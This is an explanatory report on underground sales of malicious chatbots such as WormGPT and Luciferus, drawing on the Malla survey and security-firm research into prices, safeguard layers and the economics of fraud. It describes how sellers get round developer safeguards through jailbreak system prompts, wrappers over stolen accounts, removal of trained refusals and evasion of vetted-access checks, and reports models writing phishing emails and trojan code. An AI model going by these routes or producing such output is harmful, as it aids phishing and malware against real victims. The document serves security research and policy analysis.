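# Underground Markets for Malicious Language Models and the Economics of Misuse

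## How language models are guarded and how cybercrime is divided up

Since 2023, criminals have used hacking forums and channels on the messaging app Telegram to sell one another access to chatbots that will write what mainstream chatbots refuse to, such as malicious software or phishing emails (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). These chatbots run on language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce text and computer code on request. The sellers seldom train the models themselves. Instead, they take one that a technology company built, get around the company's safeguards against harmful use, and charge for the result. Their profits depend partly on how companies guard their models and partly on how cybercriminals already divide work and money among themselves.

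### One sale and the parties behind it

On 24 August 2026, researchers at the security company Sophos spotted an advertisement on the hacking forum Exploit for a chatbot named Luciferus. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the seller offered three subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, plus a private model trained on the buyer's own data at a negotiable price. The service's website listed different tiers, from $22 to about $47, and Sophos had no explanation for the difference. The seller claimed to run a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training and whose count is a rough measure of its size. Sophos could not verify this and suspected, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba offers for download.

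The researchers also asked the cheapest tier of Luciferus for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an intruder control someone else's computer. It returned source code and an explanation in Russian. This is good evidence that Luciferus answers such requests, but the researchers did not run the code, so the test does not show whether the answers work.

A sale like this involves five parties. The *developer* trains the original model, and is Alibaba in this case if Sophos guessed right. The *modifier* changes the model, or the instructions wrapped around it, so that it answers requests the developer meant it to refuse. The *deployer* offers the altered model as a service. *Hosts* are companies that store the model's files, run the servers or run the site where the service is sold, but did not build the model. The *buyer* pays for the service and may use it in a crime. One person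 can fill several of these roles, and outsiders often cannot tell when someone does. The deployer of Luciferus is known only by a forum account, and may have altered Qwen or picked up a version that someone else had altered.

The developer, though, nearly always has no connection to the others involved. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, their study of AI use in the criminal underground, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) argue that essentially nobody there has the resources or knowledge to build a leading model, so criminals adapt what companies and open research communities produce. Deploying an existing model requires far less of both. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the usual process in *Malla*. The seller picks a model, puts it behind a web page or on a chatbot-hosting platform, and advertises on forums and marketplaces. The buyer follows the advertisement to a shop front,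 pays, and starts typing requests. Lin and colleagues assume that such a seller has no more access to the model than an ordinary customer.

The modifier may add very little to the model. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that analysts from the Russian security company Positive Technologies and from ITMO University obtained the leaked source code of one "hacker AI". They found an open model from the French company Mistral and a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, telling the model to pose as an AI without restrictions. The model composed its answers from public articles on cybersecurity. The seller had also advertised automatic network scanning and the generation of shape-shifting viruses, but neither feature existed. Of more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 had paid.

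The literature uses "provider" for opposite ends of this chain. In the European Union's AI Act, a provider is the firm that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* uses the word for middlemen in a criminal group that the company tracks as Storm-2139. It divides the group into creators, who built tools for abusing AI services; providers, who modified those tools and supplied them to customers at various prices; and users, who generated illicit images. Microsoft's provider is therefore a deployer who also does some modifying, whereas the AI Act's provider is typically the developer, which in the Storm-2139 case was either the injured party or its business partner.

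### Who holds the files

Developers supply their models in two ways, and which one they choose largely determines what they can do about a sale like that of Luciferus after it happens.

The first is access over the internet. The files of a *hosted* model stay on computers controlled by the developer or a partner cloud company. Customers open an account and send requests through a chat page or an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests automatically. ChatGPT and Claude work this way. Because every request and answer passes through these computers, the developer can record or block them, close the account they came from, or retrain the model when a trick for getting round its refusals spreads. The developer can also retire the model. When OpenAI withdrew two older models in January 2024, three of the criminal services that Lin and colleagues were tracking stopped working.

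People nonetheless sell hosted models underground. The seller writes a *wrapper*, a program that presents someone else's model under a new name and passes buyers' requests to it. The wrapper reaches the model through an *upstream account* with the developer or a cloud company. That account may be the seller's own or stolen. All the buyers look like a single customer to the developer. Closing the account cuts them all off, but the developer may never learn who they were, and the seller can look for another account.

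The second way is to publish the files. Anyone can download an *open-weight model*, run it and change how it behaves by altering its parameters, or weights. Qwen and the Mistral model in the leaked code are both open-weight. Requests to a downloaded copy go to a computer that the developer does not control, so the developer cannot read logs, close accounts or recall the copy. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) traced the origins of thousands of *uncensored models*, which are open-weight models without trained refusals, and found that they were made by training existing models further, merging them or compressing them. It also found uncensored models built into hundreds of malicious applications.

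Uncensored models appeal to sellers because they keep working. A *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, works on a hosted model only until the developer patches the gap. Such a patch can't disable a service that runs an uncensored model, and Markovic gives this as the reason products like Luciferus last longer. However, the seller has to pay for computing, and the model is somewhat less capable. The analysts in Kommersant's report estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 5 to 13 months on cybersecurity tasks.

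A cloud company can also combine the two routes by running an open-weight model on its own servers and selling access to it. The company then sees the requests and can act on them, but the model's developer still does not see them.

### The layers of safeguard

A *safeguard* is any measure that stops or discourages harmful use. Several safeguards, operated by different parties, stand between a would-be criminal and a useful answer.

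Developers can apply the earliest safeguard before training, by leaving material such as collections of working malware out of the training text. Deciding what to leave out is difficult because the knowledge that helps an attacker often helps a defender too, a problem that Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the dual-use dilemma. Someone who has the model's files can also train it on the material the developer left out. The creator of WormGPT, one of the first malicious chatbots to become widely known, claimed to have given an open-weight model extra training on malware.

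Trained refusals are the layer of protection most users have met. After the main round of training, the developer trains the model further on people's judgements of its answers, which makes acceptable answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. Testers then attack the model to find what still gets through. Lin and colleagues describe both steps for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In an example from Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*, ChatGPT responds to a request for a phishing email with a short apology and no email. Because these refusals are part of the weights, anyone who downloads an open-weight model receives them too, but can train them away.

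A filter is a separate program that checks requests to the model, or the model's answers, and blocks those in forbidden categories. OpenAI's Moderation Endpoint does this in real time. Because the filter runs outside the model, it can catch a harmful answer even after a jailbreak has bypassed the model's refusals. Whoever runs the model controls the filter. For ChatGPT that is the developer, for a model on a cloud service it may be the cloud company, and for a downloaded copy it is the deployer. A deployer running a criminal service has a strong incentive to leave the filter out.

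Account checks and monitoring focus on the customer. A developer or cloud company can ask for payment details or proof of identity, look for suspicious patterns across many requests, and shut an account down. Developers can also vet security professionals and give them looser restrictions than the public gets. Criminals want those accounts too. The security company ReliaQuest found a forum user recommending two vetted-access schemes, one for an OpenAI model and one for an Anthropic model, as "the only stable option". The user remarked that even the smartest model is useless to criminals who cannot bypass its restrictions. Another user claimed to have paid $500 for such an account. A seller then advertised them at $140 and raised the price to as much as $600, citing demand. The seller may have had nothing to deliver, but buyers would have little reason to discuss such sums if the vetting were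 easy to pass.

The last safeguard is the terms of use set by hosts, which include sites that store model files, platforms where people build chatbots from other companies' models, and firms that rent out servers or web pages. Hosts can remove anything that breaks their terms. These rules matter most for open-weight models, because a deployer who has downloaded the files controls the filters and the accounts. A host is then often the only other party that can shut the service down, but it has to notice the violation first. Poe, a chatbot platform owned by Quora, forbids illegal activity, yet Lin and colleagues observed that an account tied to one criminal chatbot stayed open there from July 2023 to March 2024.

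### Crime as a service

The people who began selling chatbots in 2023 entered an economy that already ran on rented tools. Hughes and colleagues describe how that economy developed. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled intruders built their own programs. As the web brought in more people, novices started out with tools that others had written, often with little idea of how they worked. A market in these tools developed, but they were hard to use, so others began selling help with setting them up. Toolmakers then found it more profitable to sell the tool and the help together as a continuing service.

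In *cybercrime-as-a-service*, specialists sell each step of a crime to others. One group breaks into computer systems and sells access. Another rents out a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. A customer who combines these services needs less technical skill than an intruder did in 1990. Hughes and colleagues note that most cybercrime today relies on ready-made parts.

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The operator of a ransomware service maintains the software, while *affiliates* use it to carry out attacks and share the proceeds with the operator. LockBit, for years among the largest of these services, attacked more than 2,500 victims in at least 120 countries and took at least $500 million in ransoms, according to the US Justice Department's *US charges Russian national developing and operating LockBit ransomware*. Prosecutors charged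 Dmitry Khoroshev in 2024 and allege that he arranged the design of the code, recruited the affiliates and kept the infrastructure running.

Krebs on Security (2024) reported from the indictment that the LockBit operator usually took 20 percent of each ransom. On a $1 million payment, he would get $200,000 and the affiliate $800,000. SecurityWeek's *LockBit Ransomware Mastermind Unmasked, Charged* puts his alleged total at over $100 million, about a fifth of $500 million.

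Operators compete for affiliates, and the split can shift in the affiliates' favour. Flare's *Ransomware-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the founder of The Gentlemen, a newer service, was recruiting on a forum by offering affiliates 90 percent. The division of labour is also loose. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen* reports eight affiliate identifiers in collected samples of the group's ransomware. One belonged to the administrator, who seems to take part in some of the attacks.

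Someone with a working criminal tool can gain by letting others use it, because writing the software is a small part of the job. Hughes and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to growth for many criminal businesses is dull logistical work: administration, managing customers, and turning the proceeds into usable cash. A ransomware operator who leaves the break-ins to affiliates can collect from many attacks at once, and LockBit's one-fifth share of the takings was worth far more than one person could have extorted alone. The affiliates also take on much of the immediate risk, although the operator still faces some, as Khoroshev's indictment shows.

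A malicious chatbot costs its seller little to make, since somebody else has paid for the training. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* reports that criminals learned from the early services that wrapping a model is "cheap and easy, and a slick name sells". LockBit's operator earned nothing until an affiliate's attack succeeded, and so had a reason to provide software that worked, whereas someone who sells a chatbot by subscription is paid in advance, whether or not it helps the buyer. Chester Wisniewski of Sophos told the magazine that scammers often cheat would-be scammers, especially "script kiddies", beginners who depend on other people's code. The 200 or so customers who paid for a disguised Mistral model may well have been among them.

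## The 2023 survey of 212 malicious language model applications

*Malla*, which Lin and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2024, was the first systematic attempt to count malicious chatbots and test what they produce. The researchers searched underground markets from November 2022 to October 2023, bought what they could, and checked until March 2024 which products still worked. Developers have since withdrawn nearly every model in the study, and the prices come from a market that was only a few months old, so both are out of date. The tests are still useful because the researchers gave the same requests to every product they obtained and could see how much the products differed.

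### Fourteen services and 198 public projects

Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from four forums and from five marketplaces on the dark web, which visitors reach through anonymising software. They used GPT-4 to pick out listings that looked relevant, then checked those by hand. Only 25 advertised a malicious language model service. They promoted 14 services from 11 sellers, and one seller posted 11 of the 25 listings. The earliest, for CodeGPT, appeared on Hack Forums on 12 April 2023, and the number of listings rose from two to 12 during July and August.

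The researchers asked each seller for a free trial copy and paid only if they did not get one. They got samples of nine services. Three other sellers took their money and sent nothing, and another backed out when the researchers asked what the product could do.

The remaining 198 of the 212 applications were public projects on the chatbot platforms Poe and FlowGPT, not products sold on underground markets. Lin and colleagues searched both sites for terms taken from the underground listings and found 749 chatbots. They used a program that detects "not safe for work" text to narrow these to 571, based on their titles, descriptions and other visible text. They then asked each chatbot for malicious code, phishing emails and fake websites, making each request three times. They counted a chatbot as malicious if at least one of the three answers was usable, meaning that the code compiled, the email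 was readable or the page loaded in a browser. By this standard, 125 chatbots on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT were malicious.

One usable answer in three is a low threshold, and the paper reports no test of the same requests on ordinary chatbots from the two sites, so some of the 198 might have scored no better than an unmodified model. Their creators' intentions are clearer, since the researchers found or recovered jailbreaks in the instructions of 197 of them. The malicious chatbots on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular non-malicious chatbots on the site, although nobody knows what people used the malicious ones for.

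Press coverage tended to treat the two groups as one. The news site OODA Loop, for example, wrote that the Indiana University researchers had examined "over 200" hacking services being sold on the dark web, when only 14 were for sale.

The 198 applications are not a full count of the malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) examined 24,983 chatbots on FlowGPT and classed 13,562 of them, or 54 percent, as malicious in intent. The share was 20 percent on Poe and 3 percent in OpenAI's GPT Store. The two studies used different methods, so their counts are not directly comparable, but the gap between 73 and 13,562 on FlowGPT suggests that Lin and colleagues' figure depends heavily on their search terms and tests.

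### Prices and the models behind them

Eight of the 14 commercial services charged by the month, from $64.98 for EscapeGPT to $199 for BLACKHATGPT. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT charged flat fees of $150 and $10, while FreedomGPT and DarkGPT charged by the message. CodeGPT and MakerGPT, which were each just the text of a jailbreak, cost ten tokens apiece in Hack Forums' own currency. Sellers also tried to undercut one another. EscapeGPT's seller, for example, advertised better performance than WormGPT at a much lower price.

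To find out which model each sample used, the researchers read the source code where they had it, monitored traffic between the service and its server, or examined the page that hosted it. This left some doubt about three services, so they trained a classifier on about 15,000 answers from six candidate models to identify a model from its writing style. In testing, its precision and recall were both 0.87. The classifier could only identify those six models, but its results for all three services agreed with the other clues.

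The table covers the nine services the researchers sampled. Each percentage is a share of all the answers the service gave to requests of that type.

| Service | Price in 2023 | Model | Code that compiled | Readable phishing emails | Fake sites that loaded | Status in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 50% | 100% | Website down |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% | 87% | 33% | Model retired |
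| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | 93% | 20% | Model retired |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% | 13% | Model retired |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 27% | 13% | Available |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% | 13% | Website down |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% | 87% | 0% | Available |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | GPT-3.5 | 11% | 0% | 13% | Available |
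| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% | 27% | Available |

Eight of the nine used OpenAI's models. The other, FreedomGPT, used a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 without refusals. Among the public projects, 174 ran on GPT-3.5, six on GPT-4, 16 on models from Anthropic and two on Pygmalion-13B, an open-weight model. Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was popular because it lacked the usage limits that applied to other models and because more jailbreaks for it were in circulation.

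In total, 204 of the 207 applications depended on a model that OpenAI or Anthropic hosted. This is easy to miss because the paper classes Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 as "uncensored" alongside the two open-weight models. It uses that label because the Davinci models answered criminal requests without a jailbreak; the code of WolfGPT and Evil-GPT passed requests on with no added instructions. But OpenAI hosted both Davinci models and could switch them off.

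### What the products could do

Lin and colleagues took their test requests from screenshots in the sellers' advertisements. They used 21 requests for code, five for phishing emails and five for fake websites, and sent each one to every service three times, so a service's email score and its website score each rest on only 15 answers. Sellers presumably advertise with requests that their products handle well, so the results probably make the products look better than they are.

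The services differed widely in quality. The share of answers containing code that compiled ranged from 5 percent for XXXGPT to 67 percent for EscapeGPT, though both used GPT-3.5. Much of the difference came from how often the model complied at all. XXXGPT returned something in the form of code in 14 percent of its answers, compared with 78 percent for EscapeGPT. The researchers found no clear link between price and quality. XXXGPT cost about $25 a month more than EscapeGPT, and Evil-GPT, at a flat $10, did better on all three tasks than BadGPT at $120 a month, though only narrowly on websites.

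They also used VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, to scan the code that compiled. It flagged none of EscapeGPT's programs and only one of DarkGPT's. Two security professionals examined 30 programs that had compiled and escaped detection, half from the services and half from the public projects, and judged 26 malicious and four harmless.

The services did much worse when the researchers tested whether their code did its job, rather than whether it compiled or escaped detection. The researchers asked for exploits, programs that take advantage of a specific flaw, aimed at two published flaws in the call-centre software VICIdial. They received 50, of which 22 compiled, and ran those 22 against a vulnerable copy of the software. None succeeded. Five contained an attack of the right general type, but most of the others only printed a description of the flaw or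 fetched the web page about it. The researchers then tried 39 exploits, including some written for a third flaw, on a practice system full of deliberate weaknesses. Seven worked, all from XXXGPT and BadGPT, which had two of the lowest scores for code. The services could sometimes produce a textbook attack, but not one that worked against a particular target. These results apply to models from 2023 and earlier, and current models are far more capable.

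The services were more successful at writing phishing emails. WolfGPT wrote a readable email every time, and two thirds of its emails got past a commercial spam filter, largely because they were short and so contained fewer suspicious words. No other service got more than 27 percent of its emails past the filter, and MakerGPT and XXXGPT wrote no readable ones. When asked to create a fake website, EscapeGPT produced a page that loaded in all 15 attempts, while no other service succeeded in more than a third of its attempts.

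The public projects did about as badly as the weaker services. On average, between a quarter and a third of their answers to coding requests compiled, and about a fifth of their answers to other requests produced a readable email or a page that loaded. Refusals by the models partly explain these low rates. When asked for a fake website, chatbots on Poe refused on ethical grounds in 55 percent of their answers and those on FlowGPT in 48 percent, even though their instructions contained jailbreaks.

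To test whether the generated text was convincing, the researchers showed emails and websites to 83 people recruited online. Participants recognised 78 percent of the generated phishing emails, compared with 69 percent of real phishing emails that predated GPT-3.5. For websites, the figures were 73 and 58 percent. Participants were suspicious in general, mistaking nearly two in five genuine emails for phishing, but they were clearly more suspicious of the generated ones. About three quarters of the generated emails urgently demanded account details or money, whereas most of the older phishing emails tried to start a conversation or get the reader to open an attachment. The test used only five email requests, so the crude style may come as much from the wording of the sellers' examples as from the models. The study also left out sender addresses and links, which people often use to spot a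 fake.

Lin and colleagues looked for signs that criminals had used such output and found none. VirusTotal had no earlier record of any of the generated programs, and none of 71 recent phishing emails or 36,343 phishing pages closely resembled the generated samples. This is only weak evidence that criminals had not used such output, because a model writes something different for each request and 71 emails is a very small sample. The study therefore measured what these products could make, but not the harm they did.

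### Which products lasted

Four of the nine sampled services were still available in March 2024: CodeGPT, MakerGPT, XXXGPT and FreedomGPT. This count slightly overstates how many services survived, because Lin and colleagues list CodeGPT and MakerGPT as jailbreak prompts, which may stop working but cannot shut down. Of the seven products that were more than a prompt, only XXXGPT and FreedomGPT were still available.

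BadGPT and EscapeGPT disappeared when their websites went down. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working on 4 January 2024, when OpenAI retired the two Davinci models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, which announced the retirement in July 2023, explained that the company wanted to make better use of its computing capacity and concentrate on newer chat models; it was not trying to stop crime. The notice gave customers six months' warning and named a replacement they could adopt by changing the model's name in their requests.

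Evil-GPT went on sale in August 2023, a month after that notice, when the retirement date of its underlying model was already public. WolfGPT, which sold for $150, also relied on a model with a published retirement date. Both products came as source code, so someone could have switched them to the replacement model. Lin and colleagues do not report whether anyone tried, or whether the replacement would have answered the same requests. The closures are therefore better evidence that sellers did not maintain their products than that retiring a model is a strong safeguard. Retirement also cuts off every honest customer of the model, and it had no effect on FreedomGPT.

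Over a longer period, though, developers have retired all the models the survey found except the two open-weight ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates of November 2024 for Claude Instant and July 2025 for Claude 2 on Anthropic's own platforms. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and by November OpenAI no longer listed either among its upcoming shutdowns.

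In March 2024, 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up, including those for all five services that no longer worked. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found the names DarkGPT, EscapeGPT, WolfGPT and BadGPT still in circulation, but mostly on short-lived rebrandings or simple interfaces to public models. Someone who buys a "WolfGPT" today is probably not getting the product that Lin and colleagues tested.

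Most of the public projects also stayed online after the researchers told the hosts about them. Lin and colleagues contacted FlowGPT in October 2023 and Poe in November. Poe asked for the names of the projects, but FlowGPT did not reply. By March 2024, 87 of the 125 projects on Poe (70 percent) and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT (86 percent) were still available. Poe's lower percentage may mean that it removed some of the projects named, but the researchers could not establish why any project had disappeared, and some creators may have deleted their own.

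### The comparison with ordinary malware

Lin and colleagues argue that malicious chatbots are a cheaper source of malicious code than traditional malware sellers. They say the services cost $5 to $199, although nothing in their own price list costs $5. They compare these prices with that of a single product, the Charybdis worm, a self-spreading program that sold for $399.

The $199 and $399 prices are not very comparable. BLACKHATGPT charges $199 a month, so a subscriber has paid $398 after two months and $597 after three, while the $399 buys a finished program. A chatbot subscriber still has to get code out of the model, make it work and find a way to spread it. In the researchers' own tests, the best service produced code that compiled two times in three. BLACKHATGPT was also one of the services the researchers paid for but never received, so its price is a poor guide to what a working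 service costs.

The worm was not typical of the malware market either. HP Wolf Security's *The Evolution of Cybercrime Report* (2022), which drew on dark web listings from early 2022, found that 76 percent of advertisements for malware and 91 percent of those for exploits asked less than $10. Most of the chatbots look expensive by comparison. HP's figures do not settle the matter, since they do not cover how well a $10 program worked, but they show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of a $399 product.

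Lin and colleagues also tested publicly posted jailbreaks, which buyers could have used for almost nothing. Of these, 96 still worked on GPT-3.5. On average, the paid services' code was slightly more similar to code from these jailbreaks than to code from other paid services. In the closest case, a program from a paid product and one from a free jailbreak differed only in their comments. By 2025, when the same group published *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, experienced forum users were showing newcomers how to build their own substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT.

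## WormGPT and its imitators: what buyers paid for

WormGPT was the best known of the 14 services in the 2023 survey, but Lin and colleagues couldn't test it because they paid for access and received nothing. WormGPT's sellers still took in more than $28,000 in under two months. After they closed the service, other people began selling chatbots under the same name.

### The original WormGPT

The seller introduced WormGPT on Hack Forums in 2023 as an alternative to ChatGPT that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff" (Krebs on Security, 2023). Accounts differ on the month. Unit 42 puts the launch in July, Information Security Buzz dates the first sighting to June, and *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, by Ciancaglini and Sancho of Trend Micro, gives March.

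WormGPT was reportedly built on GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had released as a free download in 2021. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, a twentieth of the number that the seller of Luciferus claims. WormGPT's creator claimed to have trained the model further on confidential data, which according to Unit 42 allegedly included malware code, exploit descriptions and phishing templates. If so, the creator's own contribution was extra training on a free, two-year-old model.

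Some evidence suggests that WormGPT worked. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext asked it for an email to trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the results "unsettling". But an email is an easy test, and several weak services in the survey could write one too. ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* describes frequent complaints about how little WormGPT could do, and some users accused its developer of running a scam. One reviewer called it "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT" and found it just as restrictive. GPT-J came without trained refusals, so this reviewer had probably bought an imitation, or the seller had added restrictions or changed the model.

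WormGPT's makers soon announced that they were closing it and blamed media attention. Information Security Buzz dates the closure to August 2023, after the journalist Brian Krebs had named one of the people behind the service. In their closing statement, the makers wrote that anyone could get the same results by using a well-known jailbreak on ChatGPT. They were probably right, given how many free jailbreaks still worked on GPT-3.5 in the 2023 survey, though being under so much scrutiny gave them a reason to play down their product.

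### Where the $28,325 came from

Lin and colleagues identified a Bitcoin address and an Ethereum address that WormGPT used, and looked up the payments in public transaction records. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the two addresses received 84 payments totaling $28,325, or about $16,000 a month.

The 84 payments averaged $337, but few can have been close to that amount. The 27 Bitcoin payments brought in $26,783, nearly 95 percent of the money. They averaged about $992 each, many times the monthly price of €109 (then about $120) that Lin and colleagues list. Some may have been for the licences that Krebs on Security says sold for €500 to €5,000. The 57 Ethereum payments brought in only $1,542, or about $27 each. At most 12 of them can have covered the full monthly price, so at least 45 were for less. These small payments seem inconsistent with Lin and colleagues' statement that they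 checked that the amounts matched the service's prices. The 84 payments also do not necessarily represent 84 subscribers.

The developer claimed in August 2023 to have roughly 200 paying customers. Two hundred monthly subscriptions would have cost about $24,000, not far from the $28,325 traced to the two addresses, but those addresses received fewer than 100 payments. The developer may have exaggerated, or may also have taken money in other ways, in which case the traced total is an underestimate.

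The income also doesn't prove that customers got a working product. WormGPT's website promised to email access automatically once a payment was confirmed. Lin and colleagues paid but never received access, and several people on underground forums reported the same. The researchers' payment may be part of the $28,325.

Some of these failures may have happened because the website kept taking money after the owners stopped running the chatbot. If the makers closed WormGPT in August, customers kept paying for weeks, since the last traced payment arrived on 12 September. Lin and colleagues found the shop front still online in June 2024.

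### What became of the name

Press coverage helped to close WormGPT, but it also made the name valuable to other sellers. New versions appeared on BreachForums, another underground forum, from October 2024. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* reports that the security company Cato Networks found WormGPT variants on Telegram that ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. Both are much stronger than GPT-J, so these variants were probably more capable than the original.

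Ciancaglini and Sancho found more Telegram channels using the WormGPT name, along with several chatbots on FlowGPT, and thought it very unlikely that any were connected to the original. The operator of Xanthorox, a service covered in the next section, reportedly started out in a failed partnership with one of the groups using that name.

The copy that Unit 42 calls WormGPT 4 went on sale around 27 September 2025. It cost $50 a month, $110 for three months, $175 a year or $220 for life, and buyers could also get the full source code. Its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, but joining was free, so not all of them were necessarily customers. The operators would not say which model they used or whether they had trained it themselves.

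The monthly price was less than half of what the original had charged, and lifetime access cost less than five months' subscription. Lifetime access saved buyers money only if the service lasted at least five months, and the original may have lasted about two. Such terms make more sense for a seller who expected to disappear, and so wanted as much money as possible in advance, than for one who expected to be in business for years.

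Another group using the WormGPT name asked for investments instead of subscriptions. It claimed on its website to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors to build a "next-generation" model without restrictions. That would be an average of just over $20,000 per investor, and in total more than a hundred times the traced income of the original WormGPT. Ciancaglini and Sancho doubted the figure and were still investigating it when they published. The claim is an advertisement aimed at further investors, so it is poor evidence of how much money this market attracts.

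Some imitators, such as KawaiiGPT, are free to download. Researchers first identified KawaiiGPT in July 2025, and Unit 42 set it up in less than five minutes. Its creator reported more than 500 registered users. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that it is a wrapper for commercial models, including DeepSeek, Google's Gemini and Kimi-K2, although its creator described it as a custom-built model. When Unit 42 tested it, it produced a phishing email, a ransom note and simple attack scripts. KawaiiGPT therefore offers much the same things as WormGPT 4, which costs $50 a month, although Unit 42 thought KawaiiGPT's attack code might be less complex.

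### What a leak showed about one service

Outsiders usually know these services only from advertisements and a few test questions. More is known about the "hacker AI" whose leaked code contained an ordinary Mistral model, because Kommersant also reported how many people had registered and how many had paid.

About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered users had paid, or at most about 5 percent. Its income remains unknown. Kommersant reported prices of $60 to $700 for the whole market, but not this service's own price or how long its customers stayed.

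The low share of paying users has two plausible explanations. Most people may have looked at the service, found it disappointing and left, which would suggest that potential buyers are fairly good at spotting a bad product. Or most may have been curious visitors, including security researchers, who never intended to pay. In that case, the 200 who paid could include most of the people who wanted a criminal chatbot, and they may have paid because they believed the seller's false claims about network scanning and virus generation.

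Those 200 people did get answers for their money, though the answers drew on public articles. An experienced criminal could have read the articles for free, but a beginner might have taken the answers for expert advice.

### The market for lemons

In his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when buyers cannot judge what they are buying. A "lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Only the owner of a used car knows whether it is any good, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price.

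Akerlof gave a numerical example, restated here in dollars. Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50 percent more to a buyer than to its owner. Every car should then change hands, because both sides would gain. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so buyers will not pay $1,000.

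If the price falls to $750, the owners of the better cars withdraw. The average car on offer is now worth $375 to its owner and about $560 to a buyer, so $750 is too much as well. At any price *p* up to $2,000, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 0.75*p* to a buyer. Buyers would always be paying more than they could expect to get, so no cars sell. Trade could continue if each car were worth more than twice as much to a buyer as to its owner.

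Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio of Microsoft Research applied this reasoning to criminals in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009). They studied chat channels where people traded stolen card numbers and passwords. Many traders were "rippers", who took the money and sent nothing or sold goods that did not work. Their victims could hardly go to the police, and a ripper with a bad reputation could return under a new name.

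Buyers therefore offer less for everything because of the risk of being cheated. Herley and Florêncio compare this to a tax on every honest deal. Sellers with valuable goods can avoid the tax by using the goods themselves or dealing only with partners they trust, so they leave the open market. This leaves mostly newcomers, sellers whose goods are hard to turn into cash, and rippers who cheat both. Herley and Florêncio conclude that estimates of the size of these markets were hugely exaggerated because the people making them took the advertisements at face value.

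The purchases in the 2023 survey give a rough idea of how large this tax was for chatbots. Lin and colleagues paid for ten products and received seven. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT sent nothing. If all ten products had cost the same, the researchers would have spent $143 for every $100 worth of products they received, whether or not those products worked. Ten purchases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the researchers probably lost a larger share of their money than this, because BLACKHATGPT was the most expensive subscription in the survey.

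Chatbots differ from Akerlof's cars, though, because sellers can sell access without giving up the product. The owner of a good car may keep it if the price is too low, but someone who has built a working wrapper can serve another customer for little more than the cost of computing, and may be willing to do so for $20 a month. Low prices therefore need not drive working wrappers off the market. They do discourage sellers from spending heavily on their own models, since buyers could not tell such a model from a renamed free one and would not pay extra for it. This suggests that cheap wrappers and outright frauds will survive side by side, and that new criminal models will be very rare.

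Many buyers may also never learn that they bought a bad product, whereas the owner of a lemon finds out when the car breaks down. When a beginner's malware fails, the cause could be the chatbot, the victim's antivirus software or the beginner's own mistake, and someone who needed a chatbot to write the program may not be able to tell which.

### Reviews, samples, escrow and brands

Honest sellers in a market for lemons need a way to show that their products are better. Criminal forums have several, some of which work better than others.

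Reviews seem somewhat informative. Lin and colleagues found feedback on ten of the 25 listings they studied, with consistent praise for Evil-GPT, WolfGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT. In the researchers' tests, at least 87 percent of each of these four services' answers were readable phishing emails, while none of the other five services exceeded 50 percent. Code quality explains the praise less well, since FreedomGPT's code compiled only about a fifth of the time.

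Good reviews did not protect buyers for long. Three of the four products stopped working in January 2024, but their advertisements stayed up. Complaints were also easy to miss. The researchers found no reports of scams on the listing pages, but found some about WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD on other discussion pages. WormGPT's makers closed its feedback thread when they ended the project.

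According to the security company LevelBlue, the seller of FraudGPT falsely claimed to have thousands of proven sales and reviews. The seller asked between $90 and $200 for a one-month subscription, depending on the site.

A reputation from other work may be more reliable, because the seller has more to lose, but it does not guarantee a good chatbot. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes the seller of a service called Apex AI as someone with positive feedback from other users, known mainly for building websites and control panels and for "sniffers", tools that capture data.

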